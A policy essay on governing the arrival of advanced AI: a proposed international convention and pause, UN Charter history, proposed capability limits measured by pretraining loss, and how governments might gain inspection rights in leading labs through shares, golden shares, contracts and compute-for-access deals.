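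MacAskill thinks a fixed starting point would help politicians act. AI progress is gradual, so no particular day seems like the right time to respond, but a formal announcement that the intelligence explosion had begun would provide one. Researchers and campaigners would also have a reason to prepare proposals years ahead.

### How the UN Charter was written

MacAskill compares the convention to the founding of the United Nations. Countries earned membership partly by joining the Allies, much as they would earn a seat at the convention by pausing. He also writes that the United States produced almost all of the UN Charter's text, but Forethought's own case study gives Britain more credit. The case study is a rough note based on 20 hours of research, mostly in two books, and no specialist has reviewed it, but its account of the timing is directly relevant to his plan.

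Leo Pasvolsky, an official at the US State Department, began planning for a new international body in 1939. The work stalled when the war started and resumed in earnest in early 1942, when a special subcommittee met 45 times in nine months. President Roosevelt received a preliminary draft in March 1943. By the end of that year the American draft had all the basic parts of the UN: a small council with a veto for the four main Allies, an assembly of all members, a secretariat and a court. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China agreed on a fuller version at Dumbarton Oaks between August and October 1944. When the San Francisco conference opened in April 1945, only a few details were left to settle. Fifty nations signed the Charter two months later.

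American sources describe the British contribution as slight. Forethought is persuaded by Ehrhardt's later history, which shows that British officials chose at several points to let the Americans take the credit because they wanted American voters to support the plan. The Soviet Union and China contributed very little to the text. Smaller countries had even less power, since any of these four countries could veto their amendments. Campaign groups at San Francisco won a mention of education, a human rights commission and a formal role for non-governmental organisations, but the governments ignored them on security and the veto.

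A one-month convention therefore looks too short for real drafting. The San Francisco conference took two months to finish a single text of about 9,000 words that the main powers had already mostly settled. Delegates at MacAskill's convention would have half as long to draft treaties on ten or more subjects. AI assistance might help them, but it can't make governments want the same things. MacAskill notes that most of the work on a new constitution often takes place well before the convention. A middle power that wanted to influence the result would therefore do better to circulate good drafts now than to wait for its invitation.

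The Charter also shows how states can take advantage of loose wording. The permanent members of the Security Council can veto anything except "procedural matters". Within a couple of years, the Soviet Union was using the veto on questions that had little to do with war and peace, such as other countries' applications for UN membership. Forethought thinks Cold War tensions probably made this likely whatever the text said.

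The timing of the UN Charter gives some support to agreeing early. Nations signed it in San Francisco on 26 June 1945, twenty days before the first nuclear test. The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic weapons came only in June 1946, and a Soviet veto defeated it that December. One case can't show that an earlier plan would have passed. But the Charter's history is evidence against relying on governments to revise an early agreement later. They have amended the Charter only five times, always to make room for more members, and a review conference scheduled for 1955 never took place. MacAskill's draft treaty for a joint project is also meant to be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner.

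### Would the convention work?

The leading country could take all the power by carrying on, so it has a reason not to pause. Forethought's note on the convention gives three reasons the United States might pause anyway. First, a pause would make other countries less likely to steal American model weights, cut off chip supplies or attack first. Second, American leaders might worry about their own positions, since nobody can predict who would be in charge after an intelligence explosion. Third, they would give up only a small part of an enormous gain. The first reason is the most convincing, but it holds only if the panel acts early, while other countries can still seriously harm the United States.

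There is some evidence that labs can bear a short pause. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its top models for a time in September 2026, at what its leaders called "a real competitive cost". It is much harder for a government to stop every lab at once, just as progress becomes most valuable. MacAskill suggests that AI researchers could apply pressure by forming a union whose members would work beyond the threshold only if the United States kept its promise.

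The lack of enforcement is a more serious problem, since a dominant United States could ignore whatever it had signed. MacAskill replies that it might keep its word anyway, or that the treaties could include guarantees, such as a requirement that all further AI development take place in an international project. But a treaty should not depend on the hope that the United States will keep its word, and the guarantee would be a second, much larger agreement that the United States would have to accept within the same month. Forethought also says in its summary of the plan that it is unclear whether enforcement would work.

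A month is also too long if the leader is only a few weeks ahead. MacAskill expects a longer lead, though he admits that the plan might fail for this reason. A rival that also pauses gains no ground, so the size of the lead matters less than whether the United States could detect a rival that only pretended to pause, or a lab that moved its work somewhere secret. Rivals would also have an extra month to steal the leader's weights, but MacAskill thinks most would gain more from taking part in the convention.

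The panel could also get the timing wrong. In a comment on the note, one reader imagined the panel announcing an explosion because AI had passed some benchmark, when progress was plainly not exploding. The reader also worried that governments would wait for a dramatic moment that never came and neglect dangers that built up gradually. Announcing too early would delay AI development by a month and perhaps use up the political will to stop again. Announcing too late could make the convention useless, since by then one country might have nothing to fear from the others. It would therefore be sensible to err on the early side and to allow for a second convention. The same reader noted that some governments might promise more because they don't expect an explosion to happen. That would make promises easier to obtain now, but governments would be more likely to regret them later.

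The plan also depends on how quickly AI goes from the threshold to superintelligence. If this took days, the delegates would arrive too late, and if it took decades, ordinary politics could handle the change. MacAskill expects it to take from several months to a few years, and suggests agreeing on the arrangements beforehand so that the pause could start at once.

He considers regulating all these subjects as soon as possible the most compelling major alternative. It would give up the benefit of waiting for better information and better AI advice. But the UN's history suggests that a convention can succeed only if most of the regulation has already been drafted, so the two approaches differ less than they seem to. It makes more sense to use the convention as a deadline for the drafting than to do the drafting there.

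The Millennium Project (2025), a group that studies global futures, would start instead with the UN General Assembly. The group wants an observatory to track progress towards AGI, international certification of safe systems, a study of whether to create a UN agency for AGI, and a framework convention. The convention would set shared objectives, with flexible protocols for managing the risks. Working through the General Assembly would give every country a say, and a framework convention would let states sign vague principles first and add precise duties later. But the General Assembly can't bind its members, and MacAskill expects a UN-led AGI project to be less feasible than one led by democracies.

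### What governments have proposed

Governments have so far preferred broad statements. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published in November, opens by affirming a common responsibility to build AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". That commitment is too vague for anyone to prove that a government had broken it. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission went further in September, calling for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Others could check whether a company had met a testing requirement once someone had decided which tests it must run and what counts as failing.

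Burnham's Manchester Compact falls between these. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

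The second and third guardrails could become firm rules fairly easily. Britain is already passing a law that requires essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, and a treaty could set a similar deadline for AI incidents. A rule on outside access would also be clear, because a lab either lets independent experts in or keeps them out. The guardrail on human control is harder because, according to the AI Security Institute, nobody knows how to make models reliably do what their developers intend. If states applied it strictly, every leading lab would be in breach on the day the states signed. The guardrail on public confidence describes public opinion, so no particular party could violate it.

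The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. These standards may turn some of the guardrails into tests. Britain intends to seek an international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This makes some sense because most of the leading labs are abroad. But a British law with a reporting deadline and a right of inspection would give other governments something definite to copy. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on this through the G20 but needs the support of both the United States and China.

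### OpenAI's limits, and how to measure them

The most specific limit now under discussion comes from a lab, OpenAI. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. Labs would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each limit.

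OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested a measure for such limits, called perplexity. Before a lab trains a model to answer questions or write software, it trains it to predict the next fragment of a text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the model does this on text it has not seen. If the model gave probability pᵢ to each of the N fragments that actually came next, then:

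loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

Under Pachocki's plan, labs would not go below an agreed loss until their ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. A model that always predicted the next fragment with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's loss, measured on its own unpublished code, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. Perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1 over the same range. At 2.7, GPT-3.5's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely fragments.

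A limit on compute misses gains from better algorithms, which let a lab build a stronger model with the same number of chips. Perplexity has the advantage of capturing any part of those gains that improves the model's predictions. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a comment in which a METR researcher makes a similar point.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes the data and calls loss an excellent research tool, but gives three reasons why it is a poor basis for a limit. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a lab rewards it for good outputs. Labs can change a model's loss by changing how they train the model or format the test. And a limit on loss would push labs towards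 more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, sets out some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI models. The capability score comes from Anthropic's own index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

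A limit at a loss of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

A limit on perplexity could still slow AI down. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with equally good pretraining, capability rose 52% as fast as among the best such models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading labs, which Ivanov is not sure of, a limit would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. On these figures, a limit would slow progress but would not achieve Altman and Brockman's goal of keeping superintelligence within a fixed distance of human ability.

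The limit is a precise number, but a lab could cross it without anyone else knowing. Each lab measures loss on its own private code, so 0.80 at OpenAI and 0.80 at Anthropic mean different things, and only the trends are comparable. An outside body could put the labs on the same scale by running all their models on a secret test. Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including how well models can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research, and suggests placing outside evaluators inside the labs. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, from 2023, said that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI, but that nobody yet knew how to arrange this. Neither of the company's November essays names an outside verifier or a government overseer, so each lab would judge for itself whether it had reached the limit.

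## What can a government's money buy in a leading lab?

If a lab limits its own models and judges for itself whether it has kept to the limit, other governments have nothing to check. A government could try to change that by investing in the lab and asking for the right to inspect it as part of the deal. What it gets depends on how much it can spend and which kind of stake it buys.

### The price of one per cent

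In March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so 1% of the company cost about $8.5 billion. Britain's entire £1.1 billion AI sovereignty plan (roughly $1.5 billion) would have bought less than 0.2%.

The price has gone up since. In early November OpenAI raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026), although it had hoped for $1.5 trillion. Anthropic sold shares to the public later that month at $83 each, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). By 20 November the shares had reached $88.91 (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026), which makes the company worth about $1.6 trillion, up from $183 billion when it announced a $13 billion funding round in September 2025 (Anthropic, 2025).

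| Lab and date | Valuation | Price of 1% | Stake that £1.1 billion would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $183 billion | $1.8 billion | 0.80% |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852 billion | $8.5 billion | 0.17% |
| OpenAI, early November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $12.5 billion | 0.12% |
| Anthropic, 20 November 2026 | about $1.6 trillion | $16 billion | 0.09% |

Small sums also matter less to the labs than they used to. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its November share sales. The company has about $70.7 billion of commitments due within a year, mostly for compute and infrastructure, and Britain's £1.1 billion would cover about eight days of those commitments. The rest of Europe is not obviously better placed. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) contrasts the $30 billion OpenAI was seeking with Europe's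 €30 billion AI programme, of which only about €1 billion has been committed.

A group of states could buy much more. Leicht thinks a rival lab would cost $500 billion, which could buy 40% of OpenAI at November's valuation, though such a large purchase would drive up the price.

### Shares, board seats and golden shares

An ordinary share gives its owner part of the company's value and usually a vote on matters such as electing directors or approving a merger. It doesn't entitle the owner to delay a model or send in an inspector. Large shareholders influence a company mainly because they can help replace its directors, which they can't do at Anthropic.

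Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares, describes five classes of shares. The public could buy only Class A shares, which have one vote each. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. A government that bought every Class A share would still lose any such vote if the founders agreed. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that owners of Class A shares usually won't be able to change the result of a vote. Their votes could count for more later, because the Class F share follows the split among Class A votes if most of the founders can't agree, and it disappears once their company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

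Even a very large investment in a leading lab does not necessarily come with a vote. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%. Each stake is worth more than $200 billion, but both companies hold Class N shares, which carry no vote on general matters. Anyone can buy shares in Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, but Bostrom notes that a small group holds the controlling stake there too.

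A board seat gives a government more, because a director sees internal plans, can question the executives and votes on major decisions. It is the nearest thing to an inspection right in ordinary company law, but one director can't outvote the others. At Anthropic, the general vote, which the founders control, elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects the other four. A government that wanted a seat would have to persuade the founders or the trustees to give it one.

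A golden share is a special share that lets its holder veto named decisions. The US government received one in US Steel in 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company, and the president can use it to stop the firm moving its headquarters or shifting production abroad. In a lab, a golden share could let a government veto a training run above an agreed size, or a change to the model specification that put one person in charge. It could help enforce a lab's commitments not to do something, but it couldn't make the lab take action, such as hiring more safety staff. The government would also need a separate right to find out about these decisions before the lab carried them out.

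Anthropic's trust already has something similar, a single Class T share that lets it choose a majority of the board but carries no claim on profits. Existing trustees appoint new ones, and one of the five places was vacant in November. The trustees could offer a place to someone a foreign government trusts, though that person would have to act independently and couldn't take instructions. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

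### Money with conditions

A contract can contain whatever the two sides agree to, so it is the most natural place for safety commitments and inspection rights. Labs already accept money with conditions. The chip maker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as the delivery and deployment of AMD's chips reached certain milestones. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue. Broadcom lends Anthropic the money for rent on its chips at 9% interest, or 13% on loans issued while Anthropic is in breach.

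A government could use the same form of contract with different conditions. For example, it could promise $10 billion in five instalments, paying each one only after outside evaluators had examined the lab's newest model and confirmed that it met agreed standards. If the lab shut the evaluators out, it would lose the remaining instalments. The government would never have paid far ahead of what it had received, which partly solves the problem of paying before the lab delivers.

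But the penalty can't exceed the money still to be paid, and a lab with more than $100 billion in cash could easily give up $2 billion. If the government sued, an American court would be more likely to award damages than to order the lab to stop training a model. Conditions can also lapse when the lab finds a better source of money. As part of the November share sale, Google and AMD paid Anthropic $12.5 billion that it could otherwise have drawn only later and under certain conditions. According to Zinner, suppliers have contractual rights that their shares don't give them, but there is no evidence that they have used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

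To get a contract, a government has to pay the lab itself. If it buys shares on the stock exchange, the money goes to the previous owner, and the lab has no reason to promise anything in return. But buying this way doesn't finance faster AI development, and one reader of Bostrom's paper on investment in AGI recommended that governments buy only in this way. A government worried about the AI race therefore has to either help finance it or give up a say in how it is run. It might get better terms by offering something scarcer than money, such as sites for data centres in a compute-for-access deal.

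### What foreign state funds already hold

Foreign states have already invested in leading labs. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment firm, was among the investors in OpenAI's November round, according to Reuters. In October, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reported that investors from the United Arab Emirates and the American fund Coatue would lead a round of up to $30 billion. MGX's contribution is not public, but even the entire $11 billion raised by early November would have bought less than 0.9% of the company.

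Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, was one of many investors in Anthropic's $13 billion funding round of September 2025, which was led by the private investment firm ICONIQ. Together, the investors bought about 7% of the company. GIC's share of the round is not public.

Neither fund has announced a safety commitment, an inspection right or a board seat in return for its money. Such terms might exist privately, since investors rarely publish their contracts, and Anthropic blacked out large parts of even the supplier agreements it had to file. But sovereign wealth funds invest mostly to earn a return, and these two have had little obvious reason to give up a better price for a safety promise. Their investments are good evidence that labs will take a foreign state's money, but much weaker evidence on whether a lab would accept that state's conditions.

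### The American proposals

The United States has been debating a stake of its own since June 2026. On 5 June President Trump said the government might take shares in AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). He described the idea as making the public "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). He was still pursuing it later that month, and on 22 June Hale (*'It would make 'em rich'*, 2026) reported that he wanted ordinary Americans to grow rich from the shares.

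Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger stake. His bill would impose a one-off 50% tax on major AI companies, payable in stock. He estimates that this would give the federal government a portfolio worth $7 trillion (Cameron, 2026, *Silicon Valley Socialism*). That implies the taxed companies are worth about $14 trillion in total, so the bill must reach well beyond OpenAI and Anthropic, which are together worth less than $3 trillion.

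On 2 July the press reported OpenAI's own offer to give the US government a stake of up to 5% (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). At November's valuation, 5% would be worth $62.5 billion. OpenAI would donate the shares to a "Public Wealth Fund" that passed the returns on to citizens, and taxpayers would pay nothing. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that the talks began more than a year earlier and that the range under discussion was 1% to 5%. Anthropic did not join the plan, but it later put about 5% of its shares, as non-voting shares, into its own Public Benefit Fund.

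Congress has not passed Sanders's bill. If it doesn't do so before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the bill will lapse and Sanders would have to introduce it again. In October Cameron still described the wealth fund as an idea in circulation.

Either plan could shrink the holdings of foreign governments. A company that handed over half of itself in new shares would have to issue as many as already exist, so a foreign government's 1% stake would become 0.5%. A 5% donation in new shares would cut it to 0.95%. Since Trump and Sanders both like the idea of public ownership, foreign investors can't rely on a change of party in Washington to protect them. A host government can also withhold a benefit from a foreign shareholder without touching its shares, as Iran found with its stake in the French-based uranium enrichment company Eurodif.

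### Would a part-owner regulate less?

A government that owns shares in a lab profits from a company it may need to restrain. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises this conflict in connection with OpenAI's offer. If the US government held 5% and then made a safety rule that cut OpenAI's value by 10%, it would lose about $6 billion on paper. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the labs may want a state shareholder as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. If so, a lab could benefit from giving up 5% in return for more lenient regulation.

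*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends public stakes and argues that critics overlook their civic benefits. A more direct reply is that governments already profit from the companies they regulate, through taxes. The US federal government takes 21% of corporate profits. A 5% stake would entitle it to 5% of the remainder, raising its total claim on a dollar of taxable profit from 21 cents to about 25. It is hard to believe that the extra four cents would corrupt regulators if the first 21 do not.

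I don't think this disposes of the objection, because tax applies to every company while a stake may favour one.

 

A government that owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic would gain from rules that hurt Anthropic more than OpenAI. Officials would also see the financial cost of caution every day in share prices, which they don't see in tax receipts. Holding equal stakes in every lab would remove the favouritism, but the government would still have an interest in the industry's growth.

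A government's conflict of interest grows with the size of its stake. Britain would lose about $150 million if its £1.1 billion holding fell by 10%, which is too little to affect its policy. Under Sanders's bill, the same fall would cost the American government $700 billion, but a government with half the shares might also have enough votes to order caution directly. Cameron's other objection to the wealth fund is that technology companies are very unlike the industries that pay for Norway's and Alaska's funds.

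A partner government that mainly wants safety could avoid a financial conflict of interest by asking for control without a share of the profits. A golden share with no claim on earnings would let it stop a dangerous training run without losing money.

### Bostrom's open global investment model

Bostrom would make international investment the basis of AGI governance. His open global investment model has five elements:

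- Companies developing AGI encourage people and institutions all over the world to buy shares.
- The companies and their host governments reduce the risk of expropriation.
- The companies adopt stronger internal governance than ordinary firms.
- A government sets rules for responsible AI development, forms a partnership with the companies, or does both.
- States add other international agreements where these are desirable and feasible.

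The model could tie votes to safety commitments. In Bostrom's illustration, a company sells Class A shares with one vote each, Class B shares with 10 and Class C shares with 1,000. Anyone can buy Class A, but only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI can buy the other two. If Britain could buy $1.5 billion of Class C shares at the Class A price, it would get as many votes as an investor with $1.5 trillion of Class A. No company is likely to sell them at that price, but a middle power could still gain far more this way than by buying ordinary shares. Anthropic has also separated votes from profits, giving the extra votes to its founders.

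Bostrom claims that a company with shareholders in many countries would have several advantages over a nationalised American project or a new international body. Courts and investors already understand property rights, while a new institution might take years to set up and would have no track record. Influential shareholders in many countries would have a personal reason to oppose expropriation. Rival states could share in the profits of a project they would otherwise fear. This might make their own AI programmes smaller or less urgent, though Bostrom doesn't expect them to give those programmes up. The company and its host government could also check each other, since a dangerous project would need the support of both.

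Bostrom also argues that the model is fairer than nationalisation. He compares them by the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's people, owned equal parts of an AGI project and everyone else owned nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96 (1 − 0.042). He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's existing share ownership.

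This comparison works better for profits than for power. Suppose that seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes, as at Anthropic, and that the other 49.9% are spread like the world's shares, with a coefficient of 0.91. The coefficient for votes is then:

1 − 0.499 × (1 − 0.91) ≈ 0.955

That is almost exactly as unequal as the nationalised project. Bostrom hopes both profits and votes will be widely spread, but he also suggests special share classes to let founders keep control when they sell shares to the public. Anthropic's sale shows how easily a company can sell a share of its profits while keeping the votes.

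Some readers of the paper objected that the model would legitimise vast fortunes for founders and early investors who, in their view, had made a catastrophe more likely. One said he had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion because he didn't want to add to the danger. The reply was that society should be slow to confiscate wealth from people who followed the rules of their time, and that governments could still tax it, for instance by adding 10 percentage points to the tax rate on gains above $1 trillion.

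Another reader noticed that Bostrom's model is compatible with almost any regulation, but that he claims advantages for it that strict regulation might remove. For example, Bostrom says it needs no massive government funding and suits the labs' present owners. Those claims would be weaker if governments also spent heavily on safety and banned the labs' most profitable products. Bostrom answered that governments could buy shares but wouldn't have to, and that the owners would still prefer new investors to nationalisation.

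Bostrom wants powerful people to own shares so that they will resist expropriation, but they might also resist a long pause in AI development, because it would cost them money. The model protects a lab from its host government, which improves safety only if the lab is the more cautious of the two.

Bostrom intends the model for the period before full superintelligence, but a small stake might be worth having as insurance for what comes after. He observes that if AI made humanity astronomically rich, even a tiny share could meet almost anyone's material needs. Britain has about 0.8% of the world's people, so a 0.12% stake in OpenAI would give it roughly a seventh of what it would receive if the company's profits were divided equally among everyone in the world. That could be plenty for its people's material needs, though not for a government that cares about its rank among other states.

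### The law on foreign influence

American law makes it easiest for foreign governments to buy the shares that give them the least influence. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It can block a foreign investor from taking control of a company and sometimes, Bostrom notes, from buying a large minority stake. It can also approve a deal on condition that the investor accepts limits on its ownership, votes or access to information.

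Since a 2018 reform, the committee has been able to review much smaller investments in companies with sensitive technology or data if the investor gets a board seat, a board observer, access to non-public technical information, or a say in important decisions about the technology. A government seeking oversight would want most of these rights. A small share purchase without them would usually escape review.

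The governments of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand can qualify for an exemption from review of these smaller deals. Japan and Germany have no such exemption. The exemption doesn't cover investments that give control, and the regulations list a "special share" among the possible means of control. A British golden share in OpenAI might therefore need the committee's approval. The president can forbid a deal or order the investor to sell, and courts have very little power to review that decision.

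Export law creates a separate problem for inspectors. The United States treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the country. A British inspector might therefore need an American licence to examine a lab's model weights or code, even if the lab had promised access. The US government could also extend its controls after the parties had signed, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. An inspection contract would be much safer if the host government granted the licence as part of the deal.

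Directors' duties limit what a government can achieve with a board seat. Anthropic is a Delaware company, so its directors owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders as a whole, whoever nominated them. A government's nominee couldn't normally pass it confidential information without the company's consent, or vote to delay a model just because the government wanted it. But Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its mission of developing AI responsibly. A director who believed a model was dangerous could vote to delay it on those grounds.

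Shareholders can sue if they think the directors have failed to strike this balance. Delaware requires them to own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a national exchange, either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Almost any government can therefore afford the stake needed to sue Anthropic's directors now that the company is listed, whereas 2% of OpenAI, which is not yet listed, would cost about $25 billion. Winning would be much harder, because Delaware law protects directors who made an informed decision without a personal interest in it, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved it.

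## What else can governments without a leading lab offer or withhold?

Leading labs have plenty of money but are short of places to run their models. Leicht (2026) notes in *The Moonshot* that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent one cluster of chips from a competitor, xAI. A government that can find a site, approve it and connect it to the grid quickly therefore has something to trade. Some governments also control things the American AI industry can't do without, such as chipmaking machines, and could threaten to withhold them.

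### Compute for access

The data centres in a compute-for-access deal would mainly run a lab's finished models for customers. Leicht roughly outlined such a deal to 80,000 Hours. The host country would offer about a gigawatt of capacity, built within one to two years. The lab would promise access parity, meaning that any model it sold in the United States would also go on sale in the host country.

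Parity covers only what ordinary American firms can buy, so it excludes models that a lab supplies only to selected organisations or to the US government. A lab can also withdraw a model from everyone without breaching parity. After the export controls of June 2026, Anthropic withdrew the affected models from Americans too, so Britain would have lost them even with a parity contract. Leicht sees parity mainly as insurance against a future in which American businesses have abundant AI and their foreign competitors don't. He expects that a partner seeking restricted models will have to meet standards, probably set by Washington, on cybersecurity and links with China.

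A lab might accept because delays are so expensive. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) models a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. In its model, opening a year late would cost an American site about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value, which is more than doubling its electricity price would cost. If the loss grows in proportion to size, a year's delay to a one-gigawatt site would cost about $5.5 billion. A country that could open a site a year sooner than the lab's next-best option could therefore ask for a lot in return, and the lab would give up little by granting parity, since it wants foreign customers anyway. Labs might also want to spread their data centres across several countries in case American voters or officials turn against them.

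Leicht would have governments contract with the lab rather than with Washington, because American officials can bring unrelated disputes into a deal between governments. In December 2025 they brought up food safety standards in talks on a technology agreement with Britain. A lab that depended on a foreign data centre would also have a reason to lobby its own government against controls that would make it break the contract. But in July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A lab that can't choose its customers may not be able to protect a foreign partner.

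### The closest deals so far

In June 2026 Leicht said that no existing deal guaranteed parity. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) hosts the first overseas site in OpenAI's Stargate data-centre programme. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a partnership with the Emirati firm G42 and several foreign technology companies, developed in coordination with the US government. Leicht thinks the UAE could not have asked for much more, because persuading Washington to allow the chip exports was already hard.

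Under a memorandum of understanding, the Australian Government and Anthropic will forecast infrastructure needs together and look for ways to make Australia a "trusted regional hub". Anthropic also "intends to take steps towards" benefiting local industry and researchers through access to its infrastructure. A critic quoted in AAP's *AI giant Anthropic signs safety pact with Australia* pointed out that the memorandum isn't legally binding. Even if it were, Australia would struggle to prove a breach of the commitment on access, because Anthropic stated only an intention.

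Norway has attracted data centres without securing parity. OpenAI partly withdrew from a planned Stargate site there, and Microsoft took over much of the project. Anthropic has since agreed to pay $10 billion over six years for capacity at a Norwegian site, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic signs USD 10 billion computing deal with Volta Infra*. That contract is between two companies, and a lab that can lease a site from a private landlord for cash doesn't need to promise the state anything. A government that wants access in return has to set its conditions earlier, while the developer still needs planning permission or a grid connection.

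### Chips and chipmaking machines

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Japan makes other essential equipment, and South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. In his Forethought essay, Davidson proposes that these countries exchange chips for access, with the threat that they would be willing to supply China instead if America refused.

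A ban on new ASML machines would take a long time to hurt American labs, because chip factories could keep using the machines they already have. In a fast intelligence explosion, the effect might come too late to matter. The first factories affected would include those in Taiwan that make Nvidia's chips. ASML makes its light sources in California, which gives Washington an obvious way to retaliate. A ban on memory exports would hurt American labs sooner, since manufacturers need memory for every new AI chip. But South Korea would lose some of its most valuable exports, and it relies on American troops to help defend it against the North.

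A narrower threat would be easier to believe. Leicht suggests a "coercion shield", under which allies would restrict machines, materials and memory only if the United States stopped selling them chips. Nvidia would have a strong reason to side with the allies, because it needs their supplies to stay in business. Leicht designed the shield to protect a joint allied lab, and calls it a highly risky bet. Governments could use the same approach to protect an access deal, but only if the main suppliers acted together. Otherwise Washington could offer one of them a private exemption. Leicht doubts that Japan or South Korea would reliably join such a coalition.

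MacAskill's reasons for America to accept a pause include the danger that other countries might steal its model weights or attack it first. An ally could not credibly threaten either just to get better access. Britain and France have nuclear weapons, but nobody would expect them to start a war over the terms on which their companies buy software. A stolen model would soon be out of date, and America might end its intelligence cooperation with the thief. Either threat would be more believable from a country that thought its survival was at stake. Davidson advises middle powers with nuclear weapons to keep a force that could survive a first strike, because it would give them bargaining power.

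### Customers, expertise and diplomatic support

Davidson also wants middle powers to adopt American AI widely, so that labs would lose more money by cutting those countries off. But a cutoff would hurt the customers too. If Britain's health service depended on one American model, Washington would have more power over Britain, unless the service could switch to another supplier quickly. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* suggests that governments make binding, reciprocal purchasing commitments, which would give suppliers reliable early customers and could help create alternatives.

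Safety expertise has already given Britain unusual access. The AI Security Institute was one of a handful of organisations that tested Anthropic's Mythos model before its release, but its expertise did not stop the US government's June controls from then cutting it off. The testing was still closer to oversight than anything in an ordinary access deal, because the institute could look for dangers before customers used the model.

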